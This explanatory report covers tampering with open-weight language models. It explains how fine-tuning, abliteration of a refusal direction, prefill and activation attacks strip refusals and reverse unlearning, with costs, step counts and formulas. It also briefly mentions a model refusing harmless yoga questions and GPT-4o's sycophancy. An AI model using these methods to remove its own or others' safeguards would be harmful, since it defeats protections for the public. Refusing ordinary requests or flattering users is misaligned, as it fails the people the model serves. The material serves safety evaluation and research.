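# Tampering with open-weight language models and the threat it poses

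## Open model weights and the safeguards that come with them

Large language models are programs that continue text, and they differ mostly in their weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others, including Meta with its Llama models and the French company Mistral AI, publish them, so anyone can download, run and change a working copy. This has made capable models cheap and easy to adapt. It has also given control of the models' safeguards, the measures meant to stop them from helping with harm, to people who may want to remove them. Tampering means changing a model's weights or the intermediate numbers it computes while running. So far, the safeguards trained into Llama and Mistral models have not survived tampering intended to remove them.

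Removing a safeguard does not by itself cause harm. The altered model may be too weak to help much with anything dangerous. If it is capable enough, somebody still has to misuse it, and the harm may be no greater than that person could have done with a search engine or another model. Proof that one of these conditions is met is only weak evidence that the next one is.

### How a model comes to refuse

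CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes weights as numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns them into numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic in which the weights act as multipliers. The result is a probability for every token that could come next.

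In the main training run, or pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and keeps nudging all the weights in the direction that makes the true next token more probable. With θ for the weights and x_t for the token at position t, training pushes down the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

which is large whenever the model gave the true continuation a low probability. The formula treats a toxicology handbook and a cookery blog alike. A model fresh from pretraining has absorbed whatever its data held, dangerous material included, and has no particular habit of declining anything.

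After a model's main training run, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The main run for Llama 2, released in July 2023, covered 2 trillion tokens, while fine-tuning for the chat version began with 27,540 written pairs of prompts and responses. Annotators then wrote prompts, compared two answers to each and added separate safety labels. Meta used more than a million of these comparisons to build two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which guided the chat model's further training. Only some of this work concerned harmful requests.

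*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward. A model that is later trained to refuse therefore usually still contains the answers it refuses to give. Both stages of training adjust the same weights, and anyone who has those weights can continue training where the developer stopped.

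Some open-weight models were never trained to refuse requests. Developers often publish the pretrained "base" model alongside the fine-tuned one, as Meta did with Llama 4 and Mistral did with Large 3. A base model is awkward to use because it continues text instead of answering questions, but it has no refusal training to remove. Mistral's first release, Mistral 7B, lacked built-in guardrails even in the version tuned to follow instructions, which was released as a demonstration.

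### Open-weight, closed and open-source

An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's service, such as a chat website or a programming interface (API). Users of a closed model can still look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer what it would normally refuse. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which researchers have used to weaken safeguards. But the provider keeps the weights, and can monitor the service and shut it down.

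"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", and companies use it loosely. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, published one for AI in 2024. It requires the full code for processing the data and for training and running the model, along with enough detail about the training data for others to recreate it. Mistral Large 3 falls well short of this. According to the European Open Source AI Index's entry on *Mistral Large 3*, the weights are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which puts very few limits on use, but Mistral provides no information about the pretraining or fine-tuning data. Mistral AI still wrote of "open-sourcing" the models in its announcement, *Mistral 3*. Meta also long called Llama open source, over the Initiative's objections, although Llama's licence bars some uses.

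Someone who wants to alter a model needs only the weights, so the distinction hardly matters to them. It matters more to outsiders judging the model's safety, because if the developer does not disclose the training data, nobody else can check what dangerous material it contained or whether the developer removed any of it.

### What still binds a downloaded copy

Safeguards can be built into the model, added in software around it, or applied through the provider's dealings with its users. A closed service can use all three. A person who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards built into them, plus a licence.

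An open-weight model's built-in safeguards are its refusals and, sometimes, gaps in its knowledge, and anyone who downloads the weights gets both. A fresh copy of Mistral Large 4 should therefore decline the same requests it declined on Mistral's servers. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, though news.at points out in *Mistral Large 4* that this is the developer's own figure. The rate holds only as long as the user leaves the weights alone and does not find a jailbreak. Mint reported in *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) that Meta gave Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from October 2026, extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and deploy them on their own. How much extra training helps against a determined user has to be tested experimentally.

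Developers can also use data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Someone who downloads the model then has no suppressed answer to uncover and must supply the knowledge from another source. Casper and colleagues note that, even without tampering, filtering seems to work better for whole technical domains, such as biology relevant to weapons, than for broad tendencies such as toxicity. They also note that its value is an open question for skills like hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same material.

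External filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Providers of closed models rely on them heavily. Casper and colleagues consider them valuable to ship with open weights as well, for operators who want them, but call them trivial to disable. Someone running a local copy can simply never start the filter. A business that builds a customer-service bot on Llama has good reason to use one, but the people the filter is meant to stop, those intent on misuse, have no reason to run it.

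Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can filter and monitor use much as the provider of a closed model does. Muse Spark Open, for example, was available from Groq, Together AI and several others at its launch. But customers can switch to another host, or to their own hardware if they can afford it. Meta's small Muse Glimmer runs on a single graphics card and Muse Spark Open on two linked high-end Mac Studio computers, while the examples in Mistral's documentation for Large 4 all assume eight graphics processors. The cost of hardware is probably a real barrier to private use of the largest models, though no developer designed it as a safeguard.

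Meta's justification for its closed release depended on safeguards outside the model. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (April 2026) concluded that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" reduced catastrophic risks to a level acceptable for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. That conclusion cannot simply carry over to the downloadable version, which lacks the deployment safeguards. Meta says it checked the open version against release criteria before publishing it.

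The provider's own controls are monitoring, account bans, patches, withdrawal and licence terms. CBS News reported that when Anthropic found people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Each of these steps depended on the requests passing through Anthropic's systems. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own computers and has no accounts to ban. It can publish a corrected version, but users do not have to install it.

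Licence terms are the exception, because they bind the user wherever the model runs. But they bind only legally, and a developer that cannot see a breach can seldom act on it. Llama's acceptable use policy prohibits military use outside the United States, yet Chinese researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army built a military-intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. Licences also generally do not forbid alteration itself. Mistral Large 4's licence expressly allows further training and commercial use, and requires a separate agreement only from those who want to offer the model as a service. Such terms will influence a company with a legal department but are unlikely to deter an anonymous user.

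The same lack of control can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified its defensive work as an attack.

### Withdrawal, before and after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. After the release, outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users far too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, the company could withdraw the faulty version without users having to do anything.

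Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own page and published a repaired version, but everyone who had already downloaded the faulty one would still have had it and could have passed it on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety testing. The delay makes sense because OpenAI could not recall the weights once it had published them, whatever later testing revealed.

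Meta announced its first Llama model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a full copy on BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, which removed the copies on its site, and later to GitHub, which removed a script for downloading the weights. Neither removal affected the copies that people already had.

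Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model still becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it. This effect should be greatest for models too large for ordinary users to run. But withdrawal does not remove copies that users have already saved, and a person planning misuse has good reason to save one.

### Llama, Mistral and the laboratories now in front

Much of the research on tampering uses Llama and Mistral models, whose releases span more than three years. The table lists their main open-weight releases, along with Meta's later Muse models. For models that run only part of the network for each token, the size listed is that of the whole network.

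| Date | Model | Parameters | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | up to 65 billion | Base models only, for approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | up to 70 billion | First Llama with chat versions; many commercial uses allowed |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7.3 billion | Mistral's first model, published through BitTorrent |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | Apache 2.0 licence |
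| April to December 2024 | Llama 3 to 3.3 | 1 to 405 billion | Largest version in July 2024 |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | Research licence; commercial licence separate |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 109 and 400 billion | Last Llama models |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 and Ministral 3 | 675 billion; 3 to 14 billion | Apache 2.0 licence |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | Apache 2.0 licence |
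| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 licence |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Open version of a model closed since April |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | Available through Mistral's API from 6 October |

Neither company releases the weights of all its models. Mistral has kept several closed, including its first Large model in February 2024. Meta announced a larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but never released it. In April 2026, Meta replaced Llama in its chatbots with a closed model, Muse Spark. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta has since said the company generally holds back its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons. Meta's newest system, Muse Wonder, is closed.

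The strongest open-weight models now come from China. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) named Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the leaders in August, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, belongs with them. Mistral acknowledges in its documentation for Large 4 that Chinese open models are ahead. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are small models from 2023, so separate evidence is needed to show whether results from experiments on them hold for the models people download today.

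## What tampering is and why refusal training gives way to it

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) uses "model tampering" to mean adversarial changes to a model's weights or to its activations, the intermediate numbers in its computation. Changes to the weights are permanent and remain in every copy of the modified file. Activation changes last only while the model runs, though someone with their own copy can have the software repeat them for every request. Prompts also affect activations, since the model computes them from the prompt, but a tamperer sets some of them directly, possibly to values that no text would produce.

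A jailbreak changes only the text given to the model, so the user generally has to include it with each request. If someone instead alters the model's weights to stop it refusing, it will answer plainly worded requests from then on. Some researchers call altering the weights a jailbreak too.

Switching off an external filter is not tampering either, since the model behind it still refuses whatever it refused before. The same is true of deleting the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text. Anyone running a local copy can do this without changing the model.

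Teaching a model something new is harder to distinguish from tampering, because fine-tuning can do both. They differ in where the dangerous content comes from. Che and colleagues describe their attacks as capability elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can already do. Someone who teaches a model new material must already have that material, so the model adds less to what they had. One can usually tell the two apart by how much training it took and whether the training text contained the answers the model later gave.

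### Hard cases

A company that fine-tunes Llama on its customer-service records may weaken the model's refusals without intending any harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this effect with ordinary instruction-following data. They gave each model 330 requests of kinds that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness on a five-point scale. Training on one common dataset raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites work in which even grade-school maths problems compromised the safety training of the same Llama model. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing models under tampering, covers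 both harmless and adversarial fine-tuning. Including both seems better, since intent makes no difference to the weights and an adversary could pick innocent-looking data to get past a check.

A user can also write the opening of the model's answer and let the model continue. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) distinguish this from both input jailbreaks and parameter changes, and found it consistently effective against all the major open-weight models they tested. Under Che and colleagues' definition, this is not tampering because it changes only text. It is closer to a jailbreak, but anyone who holds the weights can always use it, whereas the provider of a closed model can decide whether to allow it.

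A base model has no refusals to remove. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of test on Llama-2-7B with and without its safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests and the chat version to none. For Google's Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4 and 2.1 percent. Someone who wants an unrestricted model may therefore not need to tamper with anything if the developer has published the base version and they can put up with its awkwardness. Fine-tuning the base model to follow instructions, without training it to refuse, changes its weights but removes no safeguard, and the outcome may be much the same as tampering with the chat version.

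The last case is fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer uses the result without ever holding the weights. Che and colleagues include this among the situations their attacks represent, alongside open and leaked weights. It fits the definition of tampering because the weights change at the customer's direction. In 2023 Qi and colleagues used such a service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. To their knowledge, the examples did not trigger OpenAI's screening of training data. They told OpenAI before publishing and noted that the company might add protections as a result. A provider can add protections because it still controls the altered model, and it can also test the model before giving the customer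 access.

### Refusals undone by a little fine-tuning

The leading explanation for this weakness is that refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge. If so, undoing refusals should take little training, the model should lose little of its general ability, and nobody should have to supply the dangerous content. Two papers from October 2023 gave early support to the first two predictions.

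Besides GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. Llama's share of worst-grade answers rose from 0.3 percent to 50.0, 80.3 and 80.0 percent respectively. The run with ten examples updated the weights five times. Meta had used far more data than this to make the model safe. The researchers checked that the training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so the model had become compliant in general and had not simply memorised answers. In a further experiment, ten examples that contained nothing harmful still raised the share to 72.1 percent for Llama and 87.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers concluded that the safety training of the time made "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

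Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that a model's size did not protect it from tampering. They fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and Mistral's Mixtral, using one graphics processor and a budget of under $200. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, which makes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model affordable. On a set of 783 harmful requests that they wrote with GPT-4's help, the original 70B model refused 744 and the altered one refused 5. On an older public set of 520 requests, the altered model also refused 5.

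The paper's test also included 103 requests about copyright, a subject absent from the fine-tuning data, and the altered model rarely refused those either, with a refusal rate of 1.9 percent across the whole test. General ability did not decline. The 70B model's accuracy went from 62 to 63 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 82 to 83 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion. This is what one would expect if the fine-tuning had changed only the model's tendency to refuse.

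Still, Lermen and colleagues mostly counted refusals, by searching for stock phrases and, for their own test set, also by having a person read the answers. A model can stop refusing and give useless advice. Both papers also used harmful requests paired with harmful answers in their main experiments, so one could object that the fine-tuning supplied some of the content. Ten examples could not have taught a model much about 330 different requests, but fully answering the objection requires removing refusals without supplying any answers.

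### One direction inside the model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. A model's activation at a given stage of its computation is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which we can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers have found that some properties of a text, such as its sentiment or topic, correspond to directions in this space. The further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the property is present. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by looking for one that separated harmful from harmless requests. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

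With x for an activation and r for the refusal direction, scaled to length one, erasing the direction turns x into

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r$$

The term in brackets measures how far x lies along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much, leaving the part of x at right angles to r unchanged. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests without this change and mostly complied with it in place. When the researchers instead added the direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

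A small one-time edit to the weights, now called abliteration, has the same effect as erasing the direction on every run. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. The edit requires no examples of harmful answers, so any harmful content the altered models produced must have come from their earlier training. This is the strongest piece of evidence that refusal training leaves knowledge in place.

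The edit also left general ability almost unchanged. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9 to 79.8 percent on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 percent on a set of maths word problems. However, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The drop was 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The researchers guess that questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. This is plausible, but it would also mean that the edit affects slightly more than refusal.

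On 159 harmful requests from a standard test, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9 percent without a system prompt, but with only 22.6 percent when given its default one. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 percent. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen models. Someone running Llama 2 at home would delete the prompt, so the higher figures matter more for misuse. But the lower ones suggest that Llama 2 still had some other way to refuse, or at least to give a harmless answer, after the edit removed the direction.

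Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and warned that their findings might not hold for larger or closed models. They also did not claim to know what the direction represents. It could represent "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only indirectly.

### The first few words of an answer

In the same month, Qi and colleagues approached the question from the output side. They took harmful requests with harmful answers already written out, and at each position k in the answer they compared the next-token probabilities of a chat model with those of its base model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ:

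$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here x is the request and y_{<k} is the part of the answer before token k. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the answers of the base model, which had no safety training, with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. When they started the chat model's answers with the first words of a harmful reply, its rate of harmful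 answers rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

The paper also suggests why safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer. People who write example refusals do not write answers that begin to comply and then stop. Later in training, the model earns rewards only on answers it produces itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. This would explain how so few updates can undo the safety training. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six, and the probabilities of the opening tokens shifted most.

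### What later research confirmed and what it qualified

Arditi and colleagues' basic result has held up in newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and adding and removing the direction had the intended effects. The claim that there is only one such direction has held up less well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found "cones" of up to five dimensions in every model it tested, meaning families of directions that all control refusal.

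Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, too vague to answer, or beyond what a model can do. Each category had its own direction, and the directions were often quite dissimilar. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. When the researchers erased the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests they should decline in the other categories. A single direction therefore doesn't fully explain refusal in general. But the refusals that survived were of vague or impossible requests, so they do little to help a developer prevent harmful use.

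Other work suggests that the ability to recognise harm survives tampering too. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split in models that take speech as input. Harmless fine-tuning raised their rate of compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87 percent, but they still detected the harm internally. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) traces the failure to a pathway near the output that connects recognising harm to refusing, and argues that this explains why refusals collapse so fast and can be restored so readily. If these papers are right, tampering leaves intact both the dangerous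 knowledge and the model's representation of a request as dangerous, but breaks the link between that representation and refusal.

Researchers do not agree on why that link is so weak. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible reasons besides the shallowness that Qi and colleagues described. Safety may depend on a small fraction of the weights. Models may also revert toward their pretraining behaviour because pretraining used far more data, or the fine-tuning data may resemble the safety training data in a way that overrides the safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) partly attributes the weakness to training models toward fixed refusal texts. These explanations can all be true, and none implies that refusal training removes what the model knows. Most of the evidence for them comes from models small enough to study in detail.

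### Eleven attacks on 74 models

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so unlearning methods try to remove it from a model that is already trained. Che and colleagues tested how well these methods work, and compared attacks that change the prompt with attacks that change the model.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight unlearning methods to make it forget biology that could help with weapons. For each method they saved eight versions at different stages of training, and they added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25 percent. To study refusals, they used nine existing variants of the same Llama model: the original, seven that others had trained further to refuse harmful requests, and one trained to comply with everything.

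Five of the attacks changed only the input. Two used the model's internal gradients to search for strings of tokens that raised its score, and a third searched for strings using the model's probabilities. In the fourth, a second language model proposed and revised additions to the prompt. The fifth was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

The six tampering attacks altered the model's internals. One shifted the numbers that represent the input tokens, and another shifted the activations in a hidden layer. A third pruned the model, deleting the weights that contribute least to its output. The other three fine-tuned the model. One of these used harmless general text, one used LoRA on text related to the suppressed material, and one updated all the weights on such related text.

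To rank the unlearning methods, Che and colleagues computed a score from the model before (M) and after (M′) unlearning:

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W(\text{random})}$$

W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and U is an average over three tests of general ability. A method scores 1 if it reduces the model to guessing on the dangerous subject without making it worse elsewhere. The table shows the best version from each method, with WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent.

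| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
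| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PullBack and project | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

Every method reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing or a little above it, but tampering restored most of the lost accuracy for seven of the eight. The exception was TAR, which was built to resist fine-tuning. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points. But TAR had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently, which explains its score of 0.09. Because of this damage, Che and colleagues did not find TAR's resistance remarkable.

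The knowledge also came back fast. According to the abstract, 16 training steps were enough to undo the best unlearning methods, and the main text adds that no run used more than 128 examples. The paper's appendix lists some runs of 25 to 50 steps on 400 examples, so those limits do not hold for every run. Even a single step on non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy on a test of dangerous biology by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A model could hardly learn the answers from one update on other material, so the knowledge must have been there all along. Most of these methods had hidden it in much the way that refusal training does.

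Fine-tuning also took less computation than the gradient-guided searches for prompts. By the researchers' count, it needed between 1 and 16 passes each way through the model, while the searches needed thousands of forward passes.

On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own input attack, which the defences' developers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. The attacks also tended to succeed on the same models. Three underlying factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked across models, which suggests that many of them exploit the same weaknesses.

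For the nine refusal models, Che and colleagues graded answers with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Tampering overcame the refusal training of all the safety-trained models. Fine-tuning was more effective than the best input attack on eight of the nine models, and the exception already complied with everything. The researchers found no clear correlation across these models between how well tampering worked and how well the five input attacks worked, but nine models are too few to expect one.

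### Why prompt tests give only a lower bound

Developers mostly test for dangerous behaviour by trying prompts. Che and colleagues argue that the worst answer such a test turns up is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Write h(M, x) for how harmful model M's answer to prompt x is, T for the prompts that testers tried, X for all possible prompts, and B for all the models someone could make from M with a given amount of tampering, including M itself. Then

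$$\max_{x \in T} h(M,x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} h(M,x) \;\le\; \max_{M' \in B}\, \max_{x \in X} h(M',x)$$

The first step holds because T is a subset of X. It is a tiny one, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The second holds because an adversary who can alter the model can also choose to leave it alone. The quantity that matters is the middle one for a closed model without a fine-tuning service, and the one on the right for an open-weight model. Prompt tests do not examine altered models.

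This logic is hard to fault, but it takes the results in the table to show how far off a prompt test can be. For the original Llama model, which had no unlearning to undo, input attacks reached 75 percent and tampering 71, so testing with prompts alone would have missed nothing. For representation rerouting, the method with the highest unlearning score, the figures were 28 and 66 percent, so a tester using only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was practically gone. The bound is loosest where a safeguard hides an ability well, which is also where a developer would be most inclined to trust the test.

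Tampering tests also give only a lower bound, because nobody can try every possible alteration. The best result from six attacks is usually a higher bound than the one from prompts, but on five of the 65 models, the UK institute's prompts got more out of the model than fine-tuning did. A commercial attack from the company Haize Labs, which works through several turns of conversation, also did at least as well as tampering on the refusal models. Che and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of what prompts can achieve. That fairly summarizes their data, but the pattern isn't guaranteed to hold.

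The argument has another weakness for closed models. If tampering brings out an ability that no prompt can reach, a test based on tampering overstates the risk from users who can only send prompts. Che and colleagues respond that tampering results help to predict the worst that new prompts will do. Adding these results to a statistical model based on other attacks modestly raised the correlation with the actual worst case, from 0.77 to 0.83, but did not consistently improve predictions of the average case. Success on WMDP-Bio also did not carry over well to a different biology test from the UK institute. The case for tampering tests is much stronger for open-weight models, because the tests imitate something that users can do. But Che and colleagues note that Meta does not mention such tests in its published accounts of adversarial testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

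All 74 models in the study derive from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the 65 unlearned ones include up to nine versions from a single method, so they are far from 65 independent tests. The study shows that the gap between results under prompt tests and under tampering can be very wide, but the gap would have to be measured separately for other model families and larger models.

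## How easily Llama, Mistral and Qwen models are tampered with

*TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models from three families, whereas Che and colleagues studied variants of a single Llama model. It includes nine kinds of attack and uses the same two measures throughout, one for harmfulness and one for general ability. Earlier researchers mostly picked their own attacks and measures, which made their results hard to compare. A model could also look resistant only because the attack was badly tuned, so the *TamperBench* researchers tried many versions of nearly every attack.

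### The models and the attacks

Sixteen of the models form eight pairs, each with a base model and a version its developer trained further for chat. The pairs are Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, and Mistral 7B. The other five models are variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that research groups had hardened against attack, and tampering mostly defeated those too. The researchers describe the Llama models as having had substantial safety training, but do not know what safety training the Mistral and Qwen models received.

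Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, and none of the nine is abliteration. Two train on harmless text, imitating a developer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it. One of these updates all the weights, and the other uses LoRA. Another two use these same methods with harmful examples, and one uses harmful examples in a language other than English. The remaining three, known as jailbreak-tuning, train the model to comply when a harmful request comes with a particular kind of wording. The ninth attack leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the numbers that represent the input tokens while the model runs.

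The researchers ran 40 trials of each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on each of the 21 models, varying the training settings and measuring the result each time. This produced 6,720 altered versions. They ran the ninth attack with only one set of settings because each run required seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run.

The reported figures are for the most harmful version, out of 40, that met a condition on general ability. This is a fair way to model the threat, since someone with their own copy can try as often as they like and keep the best result. But the highest of 40 imprecise measurements is usually raised slightly by chance, so the reported figures are probably a little too high.

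### How the harmfulness score works

The harmfulness score is StrongREJECT, the same measure that Che and colleagues used for refusals. A grading model reads each request with its answer and makes three judgements. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (r is 1 if so and 0 if not), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is. The score is

$$H = (1-r)\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}$$

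A refusal scores 0 and a detailed, persuasive answer scores 1. A model's score is its average over all the test requests.

Across the malicious attacks, the tampered versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10 percent of requests, and their answers averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting those averages into the formula gives 0.9 × 7.57 / 8, or about 0.85, which matches the average the researchers report. The tampered models answered 90 percent of the requests, nearly always in detail, so the score of 0.85 is not the share of requests answered.

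The scores also depend on the grader. For the main results, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with written grading instructions. When they switched to a version of Google's Gemma trained for the task, the average score fell from 0.85 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.76 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The main patterns stayed the same, so comparisons between models scored by the same grader are more reliable than claims that depend on exact scores.

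### Why a tampered model has to keep its abilities

Fine-tuning that is heavy enough to remove refusals can also ruin a model. To exclude such cases, the researchers counted an altered version only if its accuracy on MMLU-Pro had fallen by no more than 10 percent. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to the MMLU exam, with ten options for each question. If U₀ is a model's accuracy before tampering and U(v) is the accuracy of altered version v, the result for one attack is

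$$H^{*} = \max\,\{\,H(v) : U(v) \ge 0.9\,U_0\,\}$$

Qwen3-8B started at 59 percent accuracy, so the rule excluded every altered version below nine-tenths of that, or about 53 percent, however harmful its answers looked. Without the rule, the most harmful version produced by full fine-tuning had an accuracy of 18 percent, compared with about 10 percent for random guessing. That version complied with harmful requests, but it had lost so much general knowledge that it is unlikely to give competent help with anything difficult.

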